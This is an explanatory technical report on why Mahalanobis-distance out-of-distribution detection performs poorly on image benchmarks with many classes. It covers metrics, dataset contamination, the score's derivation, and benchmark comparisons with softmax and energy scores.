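# Why Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution detection breaks down on benchmarks with very many classes

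## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a trained model has learned. For an image classifier, an in-distribution (ID) image shows one of the classes in its training data, and an OOD image shows none of them. An ordinary classifier has no way to decline an OOD image. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that confidently labels a picture of a crab "clapping", although its training data contained no crabs. A detector should flag such a picture first, so that the system can abstain or hand it to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors. One of them, the Mahalanobis score, flags an image whose features lie far from every known class, but its results are inconsistent when there are hundreds of classes.

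### What a classifier computes

A large network, the backbone, turns the image into a vector of d numbers called its features. In the SwinV2-B network that Müller and Hein studied in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), d is 1,024. A final layer then turns the features into C numbers, the logits, one for each of the C classes. If x is the feature vector, the logits are l = Wᵀx + b, where W holds a column of d weights for each class and b holds one constant per class. The softmax function converts the logits into C positive numbers that add up to one:

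p_c = exp(l_c) / [exp(l_1) + exp(l_2) + … + exp(l_C)]

The classifier names the class with the largest p_c.

Because these numbers must add up to one, an image that matches every class badly can get as much confidence as one that matches its class well. With three classes, for example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 give the first class a softmax probability of 95%. Logits of 1, −2 and −5 give it the same 95%, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits.

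Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace this overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax function. A small increase in one logit changes the probabilities greatly, so an unknown object seldom gets the even spread of probabilities one would hope for. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

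Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. They proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor makes the network's confidence in some single class approach 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs of unlimited size and pixel values have a maximum. Still, it gives little reason to expect that confidence must fall as inputs become less like the training data.

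### Scores, thresholds and the simplest baseline

A detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. In this report, a higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD, though many papers use the opposite sign. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because the OOD images a detector will encounter can't be known in advance.

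Most practical detectors are post-hoc scores, which are computed from a trained network without retraining it. According to Müller and Hein, these scores are popular because the best networks are trained on very large datasets, some of them private, and few people can repeat that training with changes.

The simplest post-hoc score is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The score is the largest p_c, and a low value suggests that the input is out of distribution. Unreliable confidence can still be useful here because detection needs only a ranking. The digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, but it was usually more confident on real digits. When a digit and a noise image were paired at random, the digit got the higher confidence about nine times in ten.

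Other scores use the features directly, because the logits discard some of the information in them. Whenever d is larger than C, the features can change in some directions without changing any logit, and Wang and colleagues found that OOD images can stand out in those directions. The Mahalanobis score can detect these differences, which MSP misses, because it uses the features instead of the logits.

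### AUROC and FPR95

The nine-in-ten figure for digits and noise is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a random OOD image as more anomalous than a random ID image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The other common measure, FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate), is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

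Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD images the scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD images at 5 and 6 each score higher than four ID images, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD image scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images, which here means all five, so it is set at 7. The OOD images at 5 and 6 are also accepted, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%.

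If the ID image at 7 moves up to 11, AUROC drops to 80%, but FPR95 jumps to 100%, because a threshold that accepts this image also accepts every OOD image. Large test sets soften the effect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark suite, uses 45,000 ID test images for ImageNet, so the threshold can reject the 2,250 most suspicious and still accept 95%. FPR95 still depends on the ID images that look most unusual, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking, so a detector can do reasonably well on one and poorly on the other.

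The false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate also depends on which images count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positives, so their rate is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. With the original ten scores, catching all five OOD images means rejecting every score of 5 or higher, which also rejects one of the five ID images. This gives a rate of 20%, whereas counting ID images as positives gives 40% from the same scores. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

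Small test sets also add noise. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that an FPR95 measured on n OOD images has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), which is just under two percentage points for 655 images.

### The known classes and the unknown ones

Four ID datasets recur in this literature. The table gives them with the test sets that Zhang and colleagues pair with each.

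| ID dataset | Classes (C) | Training images per class (N_c) | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | within 732–1,300 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 732–1,300 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

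The two CIFAR datasets consist of colour images 32 pixels on a side. According to Krizhevsky, one of their creators, each has 50,000 training images (N), so going from ten classes to a hundred cuts the images per class from 5,000 to 500. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its creators chose the thousand classes so that none contains another, but many are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 of these classes with the same OOD test sets, so it is well suited to comparison with the full thousand.

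ImageNet-1K has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but it also has more images in every class. Any explanation that attributes the failure of Mahalanobis-distance detection to too few images per class must account for this.

Near-OOD images resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images do not. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from ID images only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ in style or domain. For example, house numbers and textures are far-OOD for CIFAR, which contains animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues kept to image content for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for them to judge by meaning which test sets were near, so they sorted those test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. This scheme is still used, for instance in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution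 Detection* (2026). It is a little circular, because near-OOD results on ImageNet are worse than far-OOD results partly by construction. "Near" also means different things for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K.

The ImageNet test sets were built in different ways. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) draws SSB-hard from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. It uses WordNet, a tree of word meanings, to add up each candidate class's distances to all thousand known classes, and keeps the candidates with the smallest totals. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) hand-picked 110 kinds of plant from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and used all of Textures, a set of images of patterns. Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O by going through Flickr photographs one at a time, without a list of topics.

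### Test sets with known objects in them

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") because they found that older test sets, meant to be out-of-distribution, contained objects from ImageNet-1K. In *In or Out?*, they checked 400 random images from each older set, put the unclear ones aside, and counted how many of the rest showed an ImageNet-1K object.

| OOD test set | Images | Content | Share showing an ID object |
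|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | varied Flickr photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 plant classes | 2.5% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image checked | none, by design |

Places, a scene dataset long popular as an out-of-distribution test set for ImageNet, had the most overlap, at 59.5%. Some of the overlap is in the labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay". The rest is accidental, as with the zebras among the striped textures.

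When a detector rightly accepts a contaminated image, the benchmark records a mistake. A flawless detector would still have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, since it would accept 95% of the contaminated images. Contamination also penalises better models more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, so a strong network that recognises the pole and accepts the image is marked wrong, while a weaker one that misses the pole and rejects the image is marked right.

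Every image in NINCO was inspected by hand and removed if even part of an in-distribution object was visible. The remaining images are clean but hard. For example, networks tend to confuse the Galápagos fur seal, one of NINCO's classes, with ImageNet's sea lion. Other researchers have responded by avoiding the worst test sets. The main experiments in *COSTARR* (2025), for instance, use unknown images from iNaturalist and OpenImage-O.

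ID test sets can also contain OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues identified 655 images in ImageNet-1K's validation set that belong to none of the thousand classes. They make up only 1.3% of the 50,000 images, but the usual benchmarks count them as ID, so a detector that correctly flags them as OOD is penalized.

### Backbones and pretraining

Five families of backbone come up repeatedly. ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and it has shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block. BiT (Big Transfer) is Google's family of scaled-up ResNets. ViT (Vision Transformer) cuts the image into patches and combines information between every pair of patches. Swin is a transformer that combines information only within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design choices borrowed from transformers.

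A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K is trained first on that larger dataset, which *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) puts at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, and then on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. The effects of architecture and pretraining are easy to confuse when comparing models. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, the ResNet was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models were all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so a worse result for the ResNet would not necessarily be due to its architecture.

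Pretraining also makes it harder to be sure that test classes are unknown to the model. All the classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, so a pretrained backbone may have already learned categories that the test treats as new. *Open-Set Recognition* notes this caveat about its own ViT result, and *ICONIC-444* (2026) similarly warns that earlier exposure to similar images can inflate detection results. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped more on the NINCO OOD classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than on the others, and found no substantial difference. This is evidence against prior exposure as the main source of the pretrained models' advantage, at least on NINCO's 64 classes. The risk is greater on SSB-hard because of its complete overlap with ImageNet-21K.

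## How the Mahalanobis score is built from class centres

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, which is the average feature vector of one class's training images. It uses a distance that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis defined in 1936. This distance takes into account that data usually spread further in some directions than in others.

### Distance in units of spread

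Suppose a network has only two features. Both average zero and have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The training points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the centre in ordinary distance. But there are many training points around (1, 1), which lies along the length of the cloud, and very few around (1, −1), which lies off to its side.

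The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this through the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance from a point x to a centre μ is

D²(x, μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This gives 1.11 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1). If the cloud is Gaussian, about 57% of its points lie further out than (1, 1) and 0.7% lie further out than (1, −1).

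Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent formula based on principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. If λ_i is the variance along direction i, and y_i is the point's displacement from the centre in that direction, then

D² = y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + … + y_d²/λ_d

In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it, so the two squared distances are 2/1.8 and 2/0.2. Even a small departure from the class centre adds a lot to the distance in any direction where the training features hardly vary. Networks with hundreds of features tend to have many such directions.

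Whitening simplifies the geometry by dividing the data along each principal component by the standard deviation in that direction, which turns the stretched cloud into a round one whose covariance is the identity matrix. Squared Euclidean distance between whitened features equals squared Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that infinitely many transformations whiten the same data, because a round cloud stays round when rotated. Rotation doesn't change distances, so all these transformations give the same score.

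### From Gaussian classes to the softmax

Lee et al. (2018) turned this distance into a detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They justified it by showing that a simple statistical model of the features gives the same kind of formula as a softmax classifier.

The model assumes that the features of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own centre μ_c, and that all classes share one covariance Σ. The density of class c at x is then

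p(x | c) = K exp[−½ D²(x, μ_c)]

where K depends only on Σ and the number of features, so it is the same for every class. If class c makes up a share π_c of the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs to it:

P(c | x) = π_c exp[−½ D²(x, μ_c)] / {π_1 exp[−½ D²(x, μ_1)] + … + π_C exp[−½ D²(x, μ_C)]}

The constant K has cancelled. Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

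D²(x, μ_c) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class, so it cancels as well. What remains is

P(c | x) = exp(w_cᵀx + b_c) / [exp(w_1ᵀx + b_1) + … + exp(w_Cᵀx + b_C)]

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. This is a softmax over linear functions of the features, which is what a classifier's final layer computes. Statisticians call the model linear discriminant analysis. From this match, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too.

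The cancelled term also explains why the distance can detect an OOD input that the softmax misses. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses an example with one feature and two classes, centred at 2 and −2, each with variance 1. At x = 2, which is one of the centres, the softmax confidence is 99.97%. At x = 6 the confidence is closer to 100%, although the point is four standard deviations from the nearest centre and its squared distance has risen from 0 to 16.

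### The converse does not hold

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax. Justifying the detector would require the converse, which is false. Stanford's *cs229 ml notes* (2021) give a counterexample with Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events. Suppose a feature averages 4 in one class and 9 in another, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds of the second class are x log(9/4) − 5, which is linear in x, so a softmax classifier can give the exact class probabilities. But the feature isn't Gaussian, and because a Poisson variance equals its mean, the two classes have different variances. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, extend the result to a broad family of distributions that includes the gamma and the binomial.

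Any distribution of features is compatible with a softmax classifier. If each feature vector gets a random class label, drawn using the probabilities a fixed softmax assigns to that vector, then that softmax is the correct classifier for the data, however the vectors are distributed. Training may still push features towards a particular distribution, but the derivation gives no reason to expect a Gaussian one.

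As experimental support, Lee and colleagues also classified test images by the nearest class centre in Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the network's softmax. With a 34-layer ResNet, nearest-centre accuracy was 94.13% on CIFAR-10, against 93.61% for the softmax, and 77.86% on CIFAR-100, against 78.08%. With a DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones, nearest-centre accuracy was further behind on CIFAR-100, at 74.01% against 77.64%.

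These results show that the centres represent the classes well, but classification depends only on which centre is nearest, while detection depends on the distance to that centre. If all of an image's squared distances grow by the same amount, its predicted class stays the same but its OOD score rises. Every squared distance includes the same term, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so classification accuracy can't be used to test it.

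Kamoi and Kobayashi consider a shared covariance implausible for softmax networks because these networks separate classes largely by angle and so tend to spread features outwards from the origin. They also fitted a single Gaussian to all ten classes together, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD images. This reached an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as the class-by-class score, so at least for this pair of datasets, detection did not depend on modelling the classes separately.

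### The algorithm

The basic method needs labelled training images and a trained backbone, but no OOD images:

1. Run all N training images through the backbone. Call the features of image i x_i and its class y_i.
2. Average the features of each class to get its centre: μ̂_c = (1/N_c) ∑ x_i, summing over the N_c images of class c.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance from all the differences: Σ̂ = (1/N) ∑ (x_i − μ̂_{y_i})(x_i − μ̂_{y_i})ᵀ, summing over all N images.
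4. Invert Σ̂ and store the result.
5. For a new image with features x, compute the squared distance to each of the C centres and keep the smallest:

MD(x) = min_c (x − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂_c)

The detector flags the image as out-of-distribution if MD(x) is above the threshold. Lee and colleagues negate MD(x), so in their paper a high score means a familiar image.

If the two-feature example has a second class centred at (4, 4), with the same covariance as the first, the point (2, 2) lies halfway between the two centres. Its ordinary distance from each is 2.83, and its MD is 4.44. The point (1, −1) is only half as far from its nearest centre, but its MD is 10, so the detector ranks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

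Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps ensure that it can be inverted. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a covariance matrix for d features has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than d images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features, so one class is not enough. Pooling the classes provides 50,000 images. Sharing the matrix also saves memory. With 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, one shared matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while separate matrices would have about 525 million.

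According to *Igeood* (2022), even the shared matrix is often not invertible, and the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions in which the training features never vary. An OOD image that departs from the training data only in those directions therefore gets no extra distance.

### Two versions with the same name

The full 2018 method was more elaborate than the version above, which uses only the features just before the final layer. Müller and Hein note that researchers have moved to this simpler version, and *MahaVar* (2026) also defines the detector this way.

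Lee and colleagues took features from the end of every block of the network, averaged each channel over the image, and fitted class centres and a shared covariance separately at each depth. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier features were often better than the final features at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from OOD images, which came from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

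They also perturbed each test image before scoring it. If z is the image's pixel values and μ̂ is the nearest centre, the perturbed image is

ẑ = z − ε sign(∇_z D²)

where the gradient ∇_z D² gives the effect of each pixel on the squared distance to μ̂. Every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction that brings the image closer to the centre. This helps if ID images move closer by more than OOD images do.

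Finally, they combined the scores from the different depths in a weighted sum. They used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated ID from OOD images in a validation set, which they also used to choose ε from eleven values. Each validation set held 1,000 images from the pair of ID and OOD datasets being tested. The detector tested on SVHN had therefore been tuned on other SVHN images, an advantage it would not have in practice.

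The additions made a large difference when Lee and colleagues tested them on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD test set. The table gives the share of OOD images detected (100% minus FPR95).

| Detector | OOD images detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
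| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

ODIN is an earlier detector that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and perturbs the input. The plain Mahalanobis score beat the softmax baseline but fell well short of ODIN. With either addition alone, it beat ODIN. A published "Mahalanobis" result on this pair of datasets could therefore be anywhere from 54.51% to 96.42%, depending on the version.

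Some of the full method's success also depended on the tuning images. Lee and colleagues repeated their tests without any OOD images for tuning, using adversarial images instead, which are known images with small changes calculated to fool the classifier. These are the detection rates for the full method on ResNets:

| ID dataset | OOD test set | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
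|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The losses are much larger with a hundred classes than with ten, but other results make it doubtful that the number of classes is the cause. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate fell on SVHN, from 82.5% to 62.2%, but held steady on the other two test sets. ODIN's detection rate also fell, from 62.7% to 12.2% on SVHN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, even though ODIN uses no class centres. At least part of the problem seems to be that settings chosen on adversarial images don't always carry over to OOD images.

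Multi-layer versions are still in use. *TrustMix* (2026) averages Mahalanobis distances from several depths without fitting any weights. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, it uses the outputs of all four main stages. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check which layers each detector uses and what it was tuned on.

### What the 2018 paper tested on ImageNet

The OOD tests in the 2018 paper covered classifiers with at most a hundred classes. An appendix reported two experiments on ImageNet-1K and concluded that the method can work well on large-scale datasets.

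One measured nearest-centre classification, with an adjustment for class size. A 101-layer ResNet reached 73.49% accuracy this way, against 75.66% with its softmax, and an 18-layer ResNet reached 63.32% against 68.69%. Nearest-centre classification evidently still works fairly well with a thousand classes, especially in the stronger network. But these accuracies have the same limitation as the CIFAR ones.

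The other experiment used scores from every block of the 18-layer ResNet to detect adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector did better than the alternatives, including one designed for adversarial images. However, an adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the task is to notice a small, deliberate change to a known object. A detector can be good at that without being able to recognise an unknown object.

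In another classification experiment, Lee and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes one at a time, computing a centre for each and updating the covariance without retraining the network. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, the Mahalanobis classifier scored 22.1%, ahead of 15.6% for a softmax classifier and 17.1% for ordinary distance to the centres.

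None of these experiments used ImageNet as the ID dataset and images of unknown classes as the OOD test set, so the paper had no direct evidence that its claim about large datasets held for OOD detection. Later benchmarks included that test, with mixed results.

### Assumptions behind the score

The score treats each class as Gaussian. If the classes were Gaussian, and their centres and covariance were known exactly, the squared distance from an ID image to its own centre would average d, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). With 1,024 features, the standard deviation would be only 45, so a threshold near 1,100 would accept 95% of ID images. An OOD image with a squared distance 10% above the average would exceed that threshold. Müller and Hein found heavier tails in some ImageNet networks. Heavier tails raise the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images, so more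 OOD images are accepted too.

The score also assumes that all classes share one covariance. This shared matrix is an average of the separate class covariances, weighted by class size. If one class spreads twice as far as this average in every direction, the squared distances of its own images will be about four times as large as they should be, and the detector will tend to reject them. With ten equally sized classes, each has a tenth of the weight in the average, but an ImageNet class has only about a thousandth, so it has almost no influence on the matrix used to score its own images.

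The score uses estimated centres in place of the true ones, and each estimate is an average over a limited number of images. Lee and colleagues found that detection remained good when they trained ResNets on fewer images, but they tested this only on CIFAR-10, whose full training set has 5,000 images for each of its ten classes.

Finally, the score uses the distance to the nearest centre as a substitute for the density of the training data. Under the Gaussian model with equal class sizes, the density at x is proportional to

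exp[−½ D²(x, μ_1)] + … + exp[−½ D²(x, μ_C)]

MD keeps only the largest of these terms. A point midway between two centres has about twice the density of a point at the same distance from only one centre, but both get the same MD. Morteza and Li proposed using the logarithm of the full sum, and proved that it ranks inputs correctly if the model holds. In their tests with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, which has 100 classes, using only the nearest centre made almost no difference. The average FPR95 was 57.01%, compared with 57.03% for the full sum.

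## What benchmarks show as the number of classes grows

The 2018 paper did not test OOD detection on ImageNet, but other researchers soon did. Between 2019 and 2023, the Mahalanobis score performed poorly in several large comparisons, although it did well in one set of results on CIFAR-100.

### Early tests on ImageNet

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, compared six detectors on ImageNet-1K and Places-434, which has 434 scene classes. They computed MD from the final features only and tuned the detectors on random noise rather than on images like the test images. ODIN, which uses the logits, did best on these datasets however they trained the network. ODIN's input perturbation probably doesn't explain its lead over MD. They seem to have perturbed the images for MD too, since they count three passes through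 the network per image for both detectors.

According to Huang and Li, this study treated half of ImageNet's classes as known and the other half as OOD. With about 500 known classes and unknown images from the same collection, this is a hard test for any detector.

In 2021, Huang and Li tested several detectors on a 101-layer BiT network trained on ImageNet-1K, using all thousand classes as the in-distribution dataset. Their four out-of-distribution test sets included two collections of scenes, SUN and Places.

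| OOD test set | MD AUROC | MSP AUROC | MD FPR95 | MSP FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 46.33% | 87.59% | 96.34% | 63.69% |
| SUN | 65.20% | 78.34% | 88.43% | 79.98% |
| Places | 64.46% | 76.76% | 89.75% | 81.44% |
| Textures | 72.10% | 74.45% | 52.23% | 82.73% |
| Average | 62.02% | 79.29% | 81.69% | 76.96% |

On iNaturalist, MD did worse than chance, scoring a plant photograph as more familiar than an ImageNet image more than half the time. Its FPR95 was slightly worse than rejecting 5% of all images at random would have given. Contamination can't explain this, because iNaturalist has so little of it. The network could also distinguish many of the plants from ImageNet images, since MSP reached an AUROC of 87.59% with the same backbone.

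Textures gave a different result. MD accepted 52.23% of them and MSP accepted 82.73%, yet MD's AUROC was slightly lower, at 72.10%. MD placed nearly half of the textures farther out than 95% of the ID images, but for its AUROC to be that low, it must have ranked the rest at about chance level. This detector could therefore still recognise some kinds of unfamiliar image with a thousand classes.

Huang and Li probably ran something closer to the full 2018 method than to the plain final-feature score. The plain score needs only one pass through the network and a set of distances, but MD took 145.4 minutes to process 60,000 images, against 3.1 minutes for MSP and 23.6 for ODIN. Their results are good evidence that a published form of the detector failed on ImageNet, but they don't show how the final-feature score performs on its own.

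### From ten classes to a thousand

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested the same detectors on all four standard ID datasets. They listed the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector separately, so their main MD row is easier to interpret. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

| ID dataset | Classes | Network | Accuracy | MD, near / far | MSP, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
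| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% | 84.20% / 89.72% | 88.03% / 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% | 58.69% / 69.39% | 80.27% / 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% | 61.93% / 74.72% | 83.34% / 90.13% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 76.18% | 55.44% / 74.25% | 76.02% / 85.23% |

Most of the drop comes between 10 and 100 classes, where MD loses 25.5 points on near-OOD images and 20.3 on far-OOD images. It recovers somewhat at 200 classes. At 1,000 classes, it scores 3.3 points lower than on CIFAR-100 for near-OOD images and 4.9 points higher for far-OOD images.

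Some of this change is not specific to MD, because MSP also does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two methods gives a better idea of what is specific to MD. On near-OOD images, MD trails MSP by 3.8 points with 10 classes, 21.6 with 100, 21.4 with 200 and 20.6 with 1,000. The gap widens somewhere between 10 and 100 classes, then stays about the same as the number of classes grows tenfold. If each added class hurt MD more than MSP, the gap should have kept widening.

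Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the initial drop. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of the smaller benchmarks, and MD's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about ten times MSP's but only a tenth of the drop. They used a single pretrained network for ImageNet-1K, so the small differences at the bottom of the table are less reliable.

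The multi-layer version did worse still, even with only ten classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it scored 60.43% on near-OOD and 73.90% on far-OOD images. Lee and colleagues had reached 99.14% against SVHN, but they tuned the detector on SVHN images, whereas Zhang and colleagues tuned it on separate OOD classes. The number of classes therefore can't fully explain the multi-layer detector's poor results on large datasets.

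The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, stayed within two points of MSP on near-OOD images in all four benchmarks, so not every score built from class centres declines as MD does.

### A contrary result on CIFAR-100

Morteza and Li reported in 2021 that MD did much better than the logit-based scores on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 57.01%, compared with 80.41% for MSP and 73.60% for the energy score.

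Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, had proposed the energy score as a replacement for MSP. It is

E(x) = −log[exp(l_1) + exp(l_2) + … + exp(l_C)]

where a higher energy means the image is more likely to be OOD. Unlike the softmax, it depends on the overall size of the logits as well as on the gaps between them. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 give an energy of −6.05, while logits of 1, −2 and −5 give −1.05, although both give the first class a softmax probability of 95%.

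The average conceals large differences between the six OOD test sets. These are the FPR95 figures from Morteza and Li, with iSUN being another set of scene photographs:

| OOD test set | MD, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-10 | MD, CIFAR-100 | Energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 15.14% | 52.79% | 39.66% | 79.41% |
| SVHN | 12.86% | 35.59% | 43.93% | 85.82% |
| LSUN-Resize | 42.07% | 27.58% | 33.35% | 79.47% |
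| iSUN | 43.80% | 33.68% | 36.52% | 81.04% |
| Places365 | 68.42% | 40.14% | 90.12% | 80.56% |
| LSUN-Crop | 39.47% | 8.26% | 98.47% | 35.32% |
| Average | 36.96% | 33.01% | 57.01% | 73.60% |

With ten classes, the energy score did slightly better than MD on average, but with a hundred, MD did much better, which is the reverse of the usual account. As the number of classes grew, MD improved on LSUN-Resize and iSUN, but the share of LSUN-Crop images it accepted rose from 39.47% to 98.47%.

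LSUN-Crop contains crops of photographs from the LSUN scene collection, and LSUN-Resize contains photographs from the same collection shrunk to CIFAR's image size. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MD accepted nearly all the crops but only a third of the resized images. Subject matter is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so MD was probably reacting to traces of the resizing. Zhang and colleagues left LSUN-Resize out of their benchmark because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

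Much of MD's lead on CIFAR-100 may depend on such images. Without LSUN-Resize, MD's average FPR95 is 61.7%, against 72.4% for the energy score. The iSUN results are so similar to those for LSUN-Resize that they may have the same cause. Without either test set, MD's average FPR95 is 68.0%, against 70.3% for the energy score, but the energy score is ahead on average AUROC, with 79.8% against 77.5%.

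However, the choice of test sets doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Both studies include Textures, SVHN and Places365. On these three, Morteza and Li's AUROCs average 83.3% for MD and 75.2% for the energy score. Zhang and colleagues used the same three plus MNIST, and their averages were 69.39% for MD and 79.77% for the energy score. For MNIST alone to account for the difference in MD's results, MD's AUROC on it would have to be about 28%, which is possible in principle but would be very strange for handwritten digits.

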